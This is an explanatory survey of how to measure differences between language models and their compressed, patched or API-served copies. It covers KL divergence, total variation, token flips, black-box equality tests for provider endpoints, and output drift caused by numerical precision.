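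Real text differs from this simple case in two ways, whose effects on the ratio nearly cancel. Wide gaps are less common than near-ties, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Felicio reproduced the ratio with a median error of about 3% by calculating the effect of random noise on the original models' scores, without measuring the copies' flips. The ratio therefore depends mostly on the original model, provided that the change behaves like noise.

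For any modification, the top token can flip only if the total variation at that position is at least half the difference between the top two probabilities. This limit is loose, since the copies typically produced only 16% of the flips it would allow.

### Why KL values from different texts don't compare

Reports usually give one KL value, averaged over all the tokens of a text. This average isn't enough to estimate the number of flips, because the estimate depends on the square root of each token's KL. For example, suppose two texts of 100 tokens each have an average KL of 0.01 nats. In the first text, every token has a KL of 0.01. In the second, four tokens have a KL of 0.25 each and the rest have zero. Averaging the square roots gives 0.1 for the first text and 0.02 for the second, so the first should have about five times as many flips, even though the reported KL is the same.

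Mathematical solutions resemble the second text in that most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. In ordinary prose, the uncertainty is spread more evenly. Across all models and corpora, the flip rate ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 times the square root of KL, so a KL of 0.04 nats can correspond to anywhere from 2.6% to 11% of tokens changing.

Felicio checked how often this would mislead someone who compares two published numbers. The test used pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, and counted how often the copy with more flips had the smaller divergence:

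| The two copies come from | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| The same model and text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| The same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL ranks copies well within one report on one text, but it exaggerates improvements. Google trained versions of its Gemma models to tolerate 4-bit rounding. Compared with ordinary 4-bit copies, these versions had 0.29 to 0.57 times the KL but 0.55 to 0.77 times the flip rate.

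Anyone who can run both models can count the flips directly, which takes no more compute than calculating a divergence. Total variation is most useful for reading other people's reports, although few of them include it.

### The predictions that failed

Most of these patterns came from exploring data that Felicio already had, so the more demanding evidence comes from predictions written down in advance. The first set concerned a new corpus of Python programs, with eight of the models from the main study:

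| Prediction for the code corpus | Models for which it held |
|---|---|
| Flips grow roughly with the square root of KL | 8 of 8 |
| Flips divided by total variation lie between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Total variation and the square root of KL keep their usual ratio at single tokens | 4 of 8 |
| The concentration of KL predicts its conversion into flips within 15% | 3 of 8 |
| All kinds of perturbation stay within 5.5% of one KL curve | 0 of 8 |

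The observed medians for total variation, 0.98 to 1.05, spanned a much narrower range than the prediction allowed. The last prediction was too strict, since only 38% of the earlier model and corpus pairs would have passed it. Even so, one kind of perturbation departed from the KL curve by 43% on code, so on a new kind of text, pruning and rounding can produce different flip rates at the same KL.

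The second set covered three models from outside the study and included copies that ran on real low-precision software instead of simulated rounding. Total variation did less well on this set. The ratio stayed within the expected band for 37 of 38 such copies, but the median for Mistral-Nemo on code fell to 0.91, below the registered minimum of 0.99, and Granite narrowly missed the minimum at 0.987. Predicting flips on one corpus from another gave median errors of 9.5% to 15.6% for total variation, against a registered limit of 10%, and 34% to 53% for KL. One 8-bit format (FP8) produced invalid numbers in 10 of 12 runs and remains untested.

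A ratio below one means total variation overstates the number of flips. This is the less harmful kind of error for someone checking whether a copy can safely replace the original.

### The search for a lossless threshold

A compressed model always has some divergence from its original, so developers would like a value below which it doesn't matter. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, start from the fact that people usually run models with sampling. Even the original's benchmark scores then vary by about 1% from run to run. They define two standards:

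- A copy is task-lossless if its benchmark accuracy stays within that variation, which in practice means keeping at least 99% of the original's average score.
- A copy is distribution-lossless if its next-token distributions are practically indistinguishable from the original's. The usual target is an average total variation of at most 0.01, although they relax it to 0.015 for some models.

The sampling variation motivates the first standard but doesn't directly give a KL threshold. To get one, Helcig and colleagues compress the model until it shows a clear loss, usually at 4 bits, measure the loss and the KL, and assume that small losses are proportional to KL. For example, one of their 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B had a KL of 0.0172 and kept 97.94% of the original's score, so a 1% loss would correspond to a KL of about 0.008.

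That number is for one model. A 4-bit copy of the larger Llama-3.3-70B, made with the same method, had a KL of 0.0244 and kept 99.9%. In a separate experiment, the researchers added increasing noise to the weights of six models, and all six kept their accuracy while KL was below 0.01. That threshold is a useful rough guide for their setup, but they computed KL from the ten most likely tokens on their own calibration text. There is little reason to expect 0.01 to mean the same elsewhere, because KL depends so much on the text.

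An average score is also weak evidence that a copy is "lossless". The distribution-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B kept 99.3% of the original's score on average but scored 2.3 points lower on MMLU. The researchers did not run an equivalence test on the scores.

They did examine this copy token by token. On 15 prompts, it preferred a different token at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9%. They describe all the changes as matters of style, such as synonyms and punctuation. But all 15 answers contained at least one such change, so under greedy decoding the copy would have written a different text each time. A cache that relies on identical answers could not use this copy.

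The flip rate is also nearly twice the rate expected from a total variation of 0.01. The two figures come from different texts, which may account for the gap, and exact ties could also contribute. Felicio found that the top two tokens had identical scores at a median of 1.2% of positions in a common 16-bit number format, and these ties account for most flips when the change is very small. A tester who counts flips in a nearly perfect copy should therefore compute the final scores in 32-bit precision.

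The stricter standard detected a difference that the benchmarks missed. On 1,319 mathematics problems, the task-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B had about the same accuracy as the original but wrote 2.2% more reasoning before its answers, which would increase the cost for an operator who pays by the token. The distribution-lossless copy wrote no more than the original.

### How much the models disagree, and whether it hurts

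The looser of those two copies had an average score 100.3% of the original's, compared with 99.3% for the stricter one. The difference may well be noise, but a copy that is closer to the original is not necessarily better.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested whether KL can be used to pick the best of many compressed versions of a model. They evaluated 28 versions of a Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a programming model from Mistral, on benchmarks for coding, mathematics, tool use and other skills. Across all versions, those with lower KL tended to score higher, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86 (−1 would mean a perfectly reversed order). Among the versions closest to the original, which are the ones people would consider using, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. Thirteen other ways of measuring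 the divergence or perplexity gave the same result.

Nikolić and colleagues chose the KL cutoffs for "closest", 0.064 and 0.027, so that no significant correlation remained below them, which means the lack of correlation is partly a result of the method. They advise against using the cutoffs as general rules. Their second definition, versions that keep at least 99% of the original's score, avoids this problem and gave similar correlations. But the groups are small. With 17 versions, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of about −0.5, so KL may help rank the versions to some extent that this study could not detect.

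The proposed explanation for the pattern is more convincing than the correlations alone. KL rose with churn (correlations of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral) but was only weakly related to the share of changed answers that were repairs. Most changes in heavily compressed models are breaks, so a high KL is a reliable warning for those models.

Felicio found an extreme example in two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B. They had nearly the same flip rate, and both had a KL of 0.10 nats on GSM8K, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

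A large divergence may change few answers. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) compressed Teuken, a 7-billion-parameter model, and compared the next-token distributions at the end of each question's prompt. The total variation was 0.56, yet only 4.84% of the answers changed between right and wrong, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The benchmark compares the probabilities of two listed answers, while total variation covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that begin neither answer. Qamar and colleagues prove that grouping tokens into answers can reduce total variation but never increase it. The ratio near one therefore applies to tokens and is not a rate of changed answers.

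### What the average over a text leaves out

A divergence describes only the text it was measured on. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou rounded the KV caches of eleven models. For most of them, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed close to the original's at precisions where the models' safety behaviour had collapsed. Perplexity is a cruder measure than KL, but KL on the same articles would have the same limitation, because encyclopedia text contains few requests to refuse.

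In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) found that KL barely changed when they drew a different random sample from the same text collection. They did not try text from another domain, so this agreement can be falsely reassuring.

Averages also give every token equal weight. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a 500-token answer about a medicine gives a flip rate of 0.2%, the same as replacing one comma. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team showed how much can depend on a few tokens. The team compared a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions trained to reason better with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. On competition mathematics, more than 83% of positions in one version and 98% in the other had almost no divergence from the original.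 The team then had the original write solutions and inserted a small share of tokens chosen by a trained version. As they inserted more, the original's performance gradually rose to the trained version's level. Inserting a similarly small share of the original's tokens into the trained version's solutions erased the gains from training.

That experiment let the models continue from the inserted tokens. Teacher forcing instead returns the copy to the original's text after every flip, so it can't show how a flip would have changed the text that followed. Helcig and colleagues found flips spread evenly along the answers and concluded that errors do not compound over longer sequences. Their method supports only the narrower claim that the copy is no more likely to flip late in a text than early in it.

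### Edits and steering push in a chosen direction

Two of these results apply to any modification. A flip requires a total variation of at least half the difference between the top two probabilities, and a tester can count flips directly. The ratio near one does not apply to every modification, because it depends on shifts that narrow gaps as often as they widen them. If a steering vector narrowed every gap near a tie, the factor of ½ in the flip formula would become 1 and the same total variation would produce twice as many flips, whereas if it widened every gap, there would be no flips.

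Even compression is not entirely like noise. Deleting layers caused about 5% fewer flips than the common KL curve predicted, and Felicio warns that testers must check whether the curve holds for fine-tuning. Kishino and colleagues found that 8-bit rounding shifts the probabilities of whole texts in nearly the same pattern for all models in a family. This is evidence against treating rounding as purely random, although the gaps between individual tokens can still move in both directions.

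Random noise is a poor guide to what a steering vector of the same size will do. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured how much a model's behaviour changes when a steering vector is changed slightly in different directions. The most sensitive direction had 50 to 3,727 times the curvature of the least sensitive one. A random vector would have about 0.4% of its squared length in the 15 most sensitive directions, out of about 4,000. Ordinary steering vectors had 1% to 5% there, and this small part accounted for a disproportionate share of the change in the next-token distributions.

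A steering vector that works must change some probabilities, and ordinary KL divergence counts this intended change together with any side effects. *FishBack* (2026) separates them by removing the tokens that the steering is meant to affect, rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and computing KL on those. This works when the intended change is a known set of words. It can't detect those words appearing in answers where they don't belong. Detecting that requires declaring where the steering should apply and comparing the outputs everywhere else.

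Averaging can hide a targeted change almost completely. In the first section's example with a clear favourite, the runner-up gained 0.10 of the probability without a flip. If that runner-up begins a refusal of a harmless request, and a safety patch causes this shift but changes nothing else in a 300-token answer, the average total variation is about 0.0003, far below the 0.01 that counts as distribution-lossless. A tester would find the change by looking at the first token separately and checking both how much probability moved and which tokens gained it.

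## Models served through an API, tested from outside

Counting token flips requires running both models, which most customers can't do because they reach a model through an API. Their program sends a prompt to a provider's servers and gets back only text, so they can't directly see when the provider changes the weights, the number format, the serving software or the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the customer's own).

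Some providers have an incentive to cheat. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models, and found widespread model substitution. One service charged for GPT-5 but appeared to run GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), tested the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered these as dated snapshots, so users knew that the models differed, but not by how much.

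When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 was 84.0% accurate at telling prime numbers from composite ones in its March version and 51.1% accurate in its June version. Half of the 1,000 test numbers were prime, and the June version called nearly all 1,000 composite, so its accuracy was about the same as chance. The March version's responses averaged 638 characters, and the June version's averaged 4. Without the instruction to reason step by step, the versions' accuracy differed by only 8.6 percentage points, so most of the drop came from a change in how GPT-4 followed the prompt.

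On 50 programming problems, the share of answers that ran and passed as submitted fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the marks removed, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version solved 52%. The update broke programs that ran the raw output but improved results for people who copied the code by hand.

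Chen and colleagues also measured a noise floor by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion questions. Between the two runs, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0%, more than twice as many, for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers differed, far more than the noise in either.

Customers who use dated snapshots at least know when to retest. Other API names point to whatever version the provider currently serves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study of ChatGPT-5 in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour reversed within two months while the name stayed the same.

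### Model Equality Testing

A benchmark detects only changes that affect its scores. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the answers themselves. An auditor sends the same prompts, with the same decoding settings, to the API and to a trusted copy of the original model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. To check whether an API has changed over time, the auditor can use the API's earlier answers as the reference.

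This requires a measure of how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where they have the same token, or the same character if the API returns only text. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, then combines three averages:

MMD = (similarity of two original answers) + (similarity of two API answers) − 2 · (similarity of one of each)

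Suppose two answers from the original match at 20% of positions on average, two from the API at 24%, and one from each at 19%. The MMD is 0.20 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.19 = 0.06. If both sets came from the same distribution, the three averages would differ only by chance, and the MMD would be close to zero.

A permutation test shows whether a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) of 0.06 between the original model's answers and the API's is larger than chance would explain. The auditor pools the answers, randomly relabels them as "original" or "API", and recalculates the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If only 12 of the relabelled sets give an MMD of at least 0.06, the p-value is 0.012. The test doesn't require a theory of how language models' text is distributed.

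In simulations with 25 prompts, 10 answers per prompt and 50 tokens per answer, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text so the provider can recognise the text later. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. Eleven failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Its answers also varied less than the original's, but the test can't determine whether this came from different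 decoding settings or different weights.

### Ranking one answer against a hundred

MMD needs several answers to each prompt, and a dishonest provider could notice the repetition and send those requests to the original model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, request one answer to each of 100 ordinary user prompts and generate 100 answers to each prompt with a local copy of the original model.

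The method scores each answer by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks under the original model, where the most probable token has rank 1 and the next has rank 2. It then computes the percentile of the API's score among the scores of the 100 local answers. If the models are the same, the API's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so the 100 resulting percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 1. A different model tends to choose words that the original ranks lower, which pushes the percentiles towards one end. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, measures how far they depart from an even spread.

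Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that a provider sends to a 4-bit copy from 0% to 100%, and averaged the rank test's power over that range. For three models the average was 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64, compared with 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63 for MMD with the same number of API requests. For 8-bit copies of two of the models, the rank test averaged 0.05, the same as its false alarm rate, so a provider could serve either copy and pass.

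The main restriction is that the auditor must run a local copy of the original, which requires its weights and the hardware to generate 10,000 answers. This rules out auditing closed models such as GPT or Claude.

### Monitoring with single tokens

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, which gives an auditor far more information per request. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the prompt "x", request one token, and record the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. Because these values vary between identical requests, they repeat the request 10 times in each of the two periods being compared. They then average each token's log probabilities within each period, take the mean absolute difference between the two periods' averages across tokens, and use a permutation test to get a p-value.

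The test was tried on 290 altered copies of five small models. When one changed and one unchanged model were picked at random, it scored the changed one higher 91.5% of the time on average, compared with 67.0% for Model Equality Testing. The new test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, was harder to detect. In one Qwen model, a LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary step.

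Hourly checks using log probabilities would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. But only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

An hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an unchanged model. For live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues therefore ignored the p-value and flagged a change only when a reading was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Over four months they found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints, 34 of them in models with public weights. None of the four providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes confirmed one, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

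*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor method that works without log probabilities. It uses prompts for which the original model's two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable. At temperature zero, such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model can widen the gap between them enough that it returns the same token every time. To find these prompts, the auditor sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers vary.

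This method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of them, showing that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

| Test | What the auditor needs | API output per test | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from the original, or older ones from the API | 250 answers of 50 tokens | Under $1 per audit |
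| Rank-based test | The original's weights, run locally | 100 answers of up to 30 tokens | 10,000 local answers |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities, now and earlier | 10 single tokens | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Near-tie prompts | Earlier answers from the API | 15 single tokens | $2.20 a year, hourly |

The two cheapest methods are best used to decide when to run a larger evaluation. They detect changes far too small to affect most answers, so detecting a change isn't evidence of harm.

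### What an equality test rejects

All four tests check for any difference from the original model. That suits testing a provider who promises to serve Meta's weights as published, because any real difference breaks the promise. A patched model should fail, since the patch itself is a difference.

Fine-tuning a model on one subject may also change its behavior on others. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 programming examples and tested it on Wikipedia passages. After 42 training steps, their test detected the change more than half the time. The result doesn't show whether the model became worse at continuing Wikipedia articles, or whether it became better at programming.

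With more data, a test for any difference between two models is more likely to flag a harmless change. Suppose a patch's only effect is to raise the share of answers that begin with "Sure" from 50% to 51%. With 250 answers from each model, a test of that share would detect the change about 6% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate. With 100,000 from each, it would detect the change more than 99% of the time.

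In a real audit, a trivial difference can be enough for a test to flag an endpoint. Zhu and colleagues found that MMD flagged one company's Mistral endpoint in every run, while the rank test flagged it in only 19% of runs. They traced the MMD result to a missing space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space cut MMD's detection rate to 21%.

System prompts are a more difficult case because they can change a model's output without changing its weights. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to five otherwise unchanged models. Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected the models in 67% of cases, the rank-based test in 53%, and their own test in 7%. Their test offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and compares how often the model picks each one. This choice depends mostly on training, so an added prompt seldom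 alters it.

The 67% are false alarms if the auditor only wants to know which weights the provider is running. But a customer receives the behaviour of the weights and the system prompt together, and a hidden prompt can do real damage. In 2025, the version of Grok on X had three incidents involving modified system prompts. A test that ignores system prompts is useful for catching a swapped model but poor at catching incidents like those.

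Another approach is to calibrate the test on differences an honest provider may introduce. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses 16 to 19 legitimate configurations with various temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts. Such settings tend to shift all the answers together, whereas a provider that occasionally uses a cheaper model adds a few very unusual ones. The method fits one temperature to the whole batch of answers, then counts those that are still far more surprising than the claimed model's own.

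With the same broad calibration, adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test never detected a provider that swapped the model on 10% of 200 requests. *API-TAIL* detected the main substitutes it tested in 33% to 100% of audits. But under providers' default settings, it never detected an older Qwen release served from the developer's own platform on 10% of requests, even when the audit used 400 requests. Tolerating more variation makes it less likely that an honest provider is flagged, but it also lets some substitutes go undetected.

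### Testing one behaviour, with a tolerance

For a patched model, it makes more sense to choose a behaviour that should stay the same and decide how much it may change. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) score each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. Their test raises an alarm only if the distribution of scores has shifted by more than a tolerance, ε, so changes in wording that don't affect the scores are ignored.

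The test works like a series of bets that the behaviour has changed too much. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and after each prompt

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where b is the score of the original's answer and b′ that of the current model's. The function φ is a small neural network, trained on the earlier prompts to exploit any difference between the two sets of scores. Dividing by e^ε makes the bets unprofitable unless the difference exceeds the tolerance. If wealth grew by 5% per prompt, it would pass 20 after 62 prompts, and the test would raise an alarm.

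If the behaviour has stayed within the tolerance, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however long the run lasts, so an auditor can check after every prompt without the build-up of false alarms that the hourly test would produce.

Richter and colleagues trained five copies of Llama3-8B, each on a different group of tasks, such as mathematics or translation, and found that average toxicity rose. When they set a strict tolerance, equal to the shift caused by changing the original model's sampling settings, the test flagged all five models. It flagged fewer as they raised the tolerance.

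The test can raise an alarm even when the new model is better. In a second experiment, the tolerance was set to the shift in translation scores caused by adding examples to the prompt. The test flagged a different model, Aya-23-8B, in nearly every run after 100 samples, although Aya's translations were much better, with an average score of 0.297 against 0.168. The auditor has to check the scores to see whether they rose or fell.

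The absence of an alarm also doesn't prove equivalence, because the test starts by assuming that the shift is within the tolerance. To certify equivalence, for instance outside an update's declared scope, a sequential test has to start by assuming that the shift exceeds the tolerance, as TOST (two one-sided tests) does.

### What a pass covers

A model can pass any of these tests and still behave differently from the original on other prompts. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Fireworks' Llama-3.1 8B endpoint passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on programming problems and general instructions. Answers to those last two kinds of prompt could also run to 250 tokens instead of 50, so either the subject or the length may have exposed the difference.

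Scoring only one behaviour narrows the coverage further, since a model can pass a toxicity test while its translations get worse. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test isn't designed to find backdoors, which change behaviour only on rare inputs.

The tests can also miss changes that appear later in an output. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could shorten answers at busy times without affecting the first token, and their method would miss it. The rank-based test uses only the first 30 tokens. A model that matched the original for the first few hundred tokens and then diverged would pass all four equality tests at the output lengths their designers used.

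## The same weights at different numerical precision: drift in long outputs

The API tests compared short answers, but a reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. Two models that differ only slightly have many chances to pick different tokens in a text that long, and after the first difference they are continuing different texts. This drift is easiest to study with a change that nobody expects to matter, such as running the same weights in a different number format.

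BF16 and FP16 are both 16-bit formats. BF16 covers a wider range of values but rounds them about eight times more coarsely. The choice often depends on a default setting, so two servers can run the same downloaded model in different formats without anyone having decided that they should. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models in both formats on 100 GSM8K problems, using greedy decoding and at most 256 tokens per answer:

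| Model | Answers that differed between BF16 and FP16 |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 59% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 66% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 100% |

Repeating a run in the same format gave exactly the same text, so the format accounts for all of these differences. The last row is a special case because FP16 sometimes produced invalid numbers in that family of models. The weights also differ slightly, because each format rounds the stored numbers differently. When Du and colleagues did all of TinyLlama's calculations in 32-bit precision and varied only the storage format, 12% of the answers still differed.

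### Drift on an unchanged server

Texts can drift apart even when the numerical format stays the same. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs of this prompt would match less than 8% of the time. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

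The cause was the number of other requests that the server was handling at the same moment. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. GPU software splits up long sums differently depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together, so one user's scores depend slightly on how many other people are using the server. When the lab switched to routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, though, the best deterministic version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of such differences, and describes a deterministic mode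 for SGLang, a program for serving models, that builds on the lab's work.

### How one token changes the rest

Du and colleagues estimate that changing the numerical format shifts each candidate token's score in TinyLlama by about 0.026. Shifts of this size occur in every answer, but they change the text only where the top two tokens are nearly tied. In 30 of the 59 TinyLlama answers that diverged, the top two tokens had exactly equal scores in BF16 where the texts split.

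In the answers that did not diverge, the median gap was 5.9. That contrast is less informative than it looks, because it compares the gap exactly where a split occurred with gaps at random positions in other texts. Du and colleagues got better evidence by recalculating the final scores in 32-bit precision only where the gap was below 0.001, about 1% of positions. This raised the share of identical answers from 41% to 63%. Most of the remaining splits began at wider gaps, where errors from earlier in the calculation had already built up.

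After the first differing token, the two runs are continuing different texts, so their next-token distributions can differ by far more than rounding error. Of the 59 pairs that diverged, 24 ended at different lengths, one of them by 236 tokens.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied the same process with a controlled disturbance. They added a tiny random vector to the numerical representation of a prompt, let a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answer with greedy decoding, and tracked how far its internal states moved from those of an undisturbed run. In about 90% of pairs, the texts stayed identical for a while and then separated abruptly at the first differing token. Before that, the distance between the internal states sometimes shrank. They interpret this as a sign of chaos, although the smooth exponential growth that defines chaos in classical systems fitted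 their data poorly. For testers, the abruptness matters more than whether the process is chaotic, because they can't use a small, steady internal difference to predict when the texts will split.

### How much text stays identical

If every token had the same chance *p* of flipping, independently of the others, the share of *n*-token outputs that stay identical would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Flip rate | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
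|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | practically none |

This formula uses the flip rate measured by teacher forcing on the original's greedy text, since both models read the same text until the first flip. At the 1.9% flip rate of Helcig and colleagues' distribution-lossless copy, a 435-token answer has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being unchanged. Flips grow with the square root of KL divergence, so a copy must have a hundredth of that divergence to write ten times as much text before its first flip.

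The formula fails badly when someone uses it to predict longer outputs from shorter ones. Du and colleagues repeated their comparison on 50 competition problems from MATH-500 with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Their GSM8K answers had averaged about 170 tokens. Extrapolating from those answers to the longer ones gives the predictions in the third column:

| Model (average length on MATH-500) | Identical on GSM8K | Predicted on MATH-500 | Observed on MATH-500 |
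|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B (606 tokens) | 41% | 4% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (438 tokens) | 31% | 5% | 30% |

Fifty problems give a wide margin of error, but the 95% interval for TinyLlama runs from 31% to 58%, nowhere near 4%.

The most likely reason is that some prompts lead to more near-ties than others. Suppose that half of all prompts have a flip rate of 1% and the other half 0.01%. After 170 tokens, 58% of the outputs are still identical, and after 600 tokens 47% are, because nearly all the outputs with the higher rate split early and the rest rarely split. If every prompt had the average rate instead, 42% would be identical after 170 tokens and 5% after 600. Differences between prompts can only raise the share above what the formula gives for the average rate, so the formula is better treated as a lower limit.

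The GSM8K results show this pattern on a small scale. Of TinyLlama's 100 pairs, 33 split within roughly the first 50 tokens, 15 in the next 50, and 11 later. The rate at which still-matching pairs split fell from about 0.8% per token in the first interval to 0.5% in the second.

Jaca and colleagues found another way the risk can change along a text when they limited how many earlier tokens the model could attend to. With a window of intermediate size, the disturbed prompt left the window before any token had flipped, and the two texts stayed identical from then on. This can't happen with a different number format, which adds new rounding errors at every token, but the experiment is further evidence against a constant risk per token.

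Du and colleagues conclude that length alone does not increase divergence over the range they tested. But their comparison changed the problems as well as the length. On any single prompt, the chance that two outputs have diverged can only rise as the text grows, because they never become identical again after the first difference. A cleaner test would take one set of paired long outputs and count how many pairs still match after 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens.

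### When drift changes the result

Changing the numerical format often changes a model's text without making it worse. On HumanEval, 74% of the programs that Qwen2.5-3B wrote differed between BF16 and FP16, but only 4 of 164 passed the tests in one format and failed in the other. The same model was less stable on GSM8K, where 9 of 100 answers were right only in BF16 and 10 were right only in FP16, though the overall scores differed by just one point. Reasoning models are especially sensitive to rounding differences, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), because a difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought and eventually to a different answer.

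Those changes went in both directions. Heavy quantization can push long outputs in one direction. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, quantized five reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters and let them write freely, with sampling. The smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, changed most on MATH-500:

| Version | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
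|---|---|---|
| Original (BF16) | 85.6% | 5,156 |
| 8-bit (FlatQuant) | 84.8% | 5,008 |
| 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 83.0% | 6,321 |
| 3-bit weights (GPTQ) | 71.6% | 6,813 |
| 3-bit weights (AWQ) | 47.0% | 23,444 |

The 4-bit copy here wrote 23% more than the original, enough to noticeably raise an operator's bill. Lotfi and colleagues describe lengths under mild quantization as close to the original's, which is fair for the larger models. Length is also not a reliable sign of damage, since a 3-bit GPTQ copy of the 14-billion-parameter model lost 5.3 points of accuracy across five benchmarks while writing slightly less than its original.

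Lotfi and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into types to find out what the extra text contained, using GPT-5 as a judge after checking it against human labels. In 19 of the original model's 72 errors, it reached the right answer but did not give it as the final answer. With 3-bit AWQ, this happened in 139 of 265 errors. One question asked for the largest eight-digit binary number. The original answered 255 in about 1,100 tokens. The 3-bit copy also reached 255, but then kept generating text about whether "eight-digit" meant something else and never finished.

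They then compared the two models' next-token distributions after identical text. KL divergence was highest where the quantized model had written words that open new lines of reasoning, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and lowest at digits and mathematical symbols. It also closely tracked the original model's uncertainty (rank correlation 0.92). This fits the near-tie mechanism, because a reasoning model puts nearly all its probability on one digit when working out a sum but splits it more evenly between checking its work again and moving on. But the vulnerable tokens vary by model. Du and colleagues found that digits were eight times over-represented among flipped tokens, perhaps because some of their models were poor at mathematics and often uncertain about the numbers.

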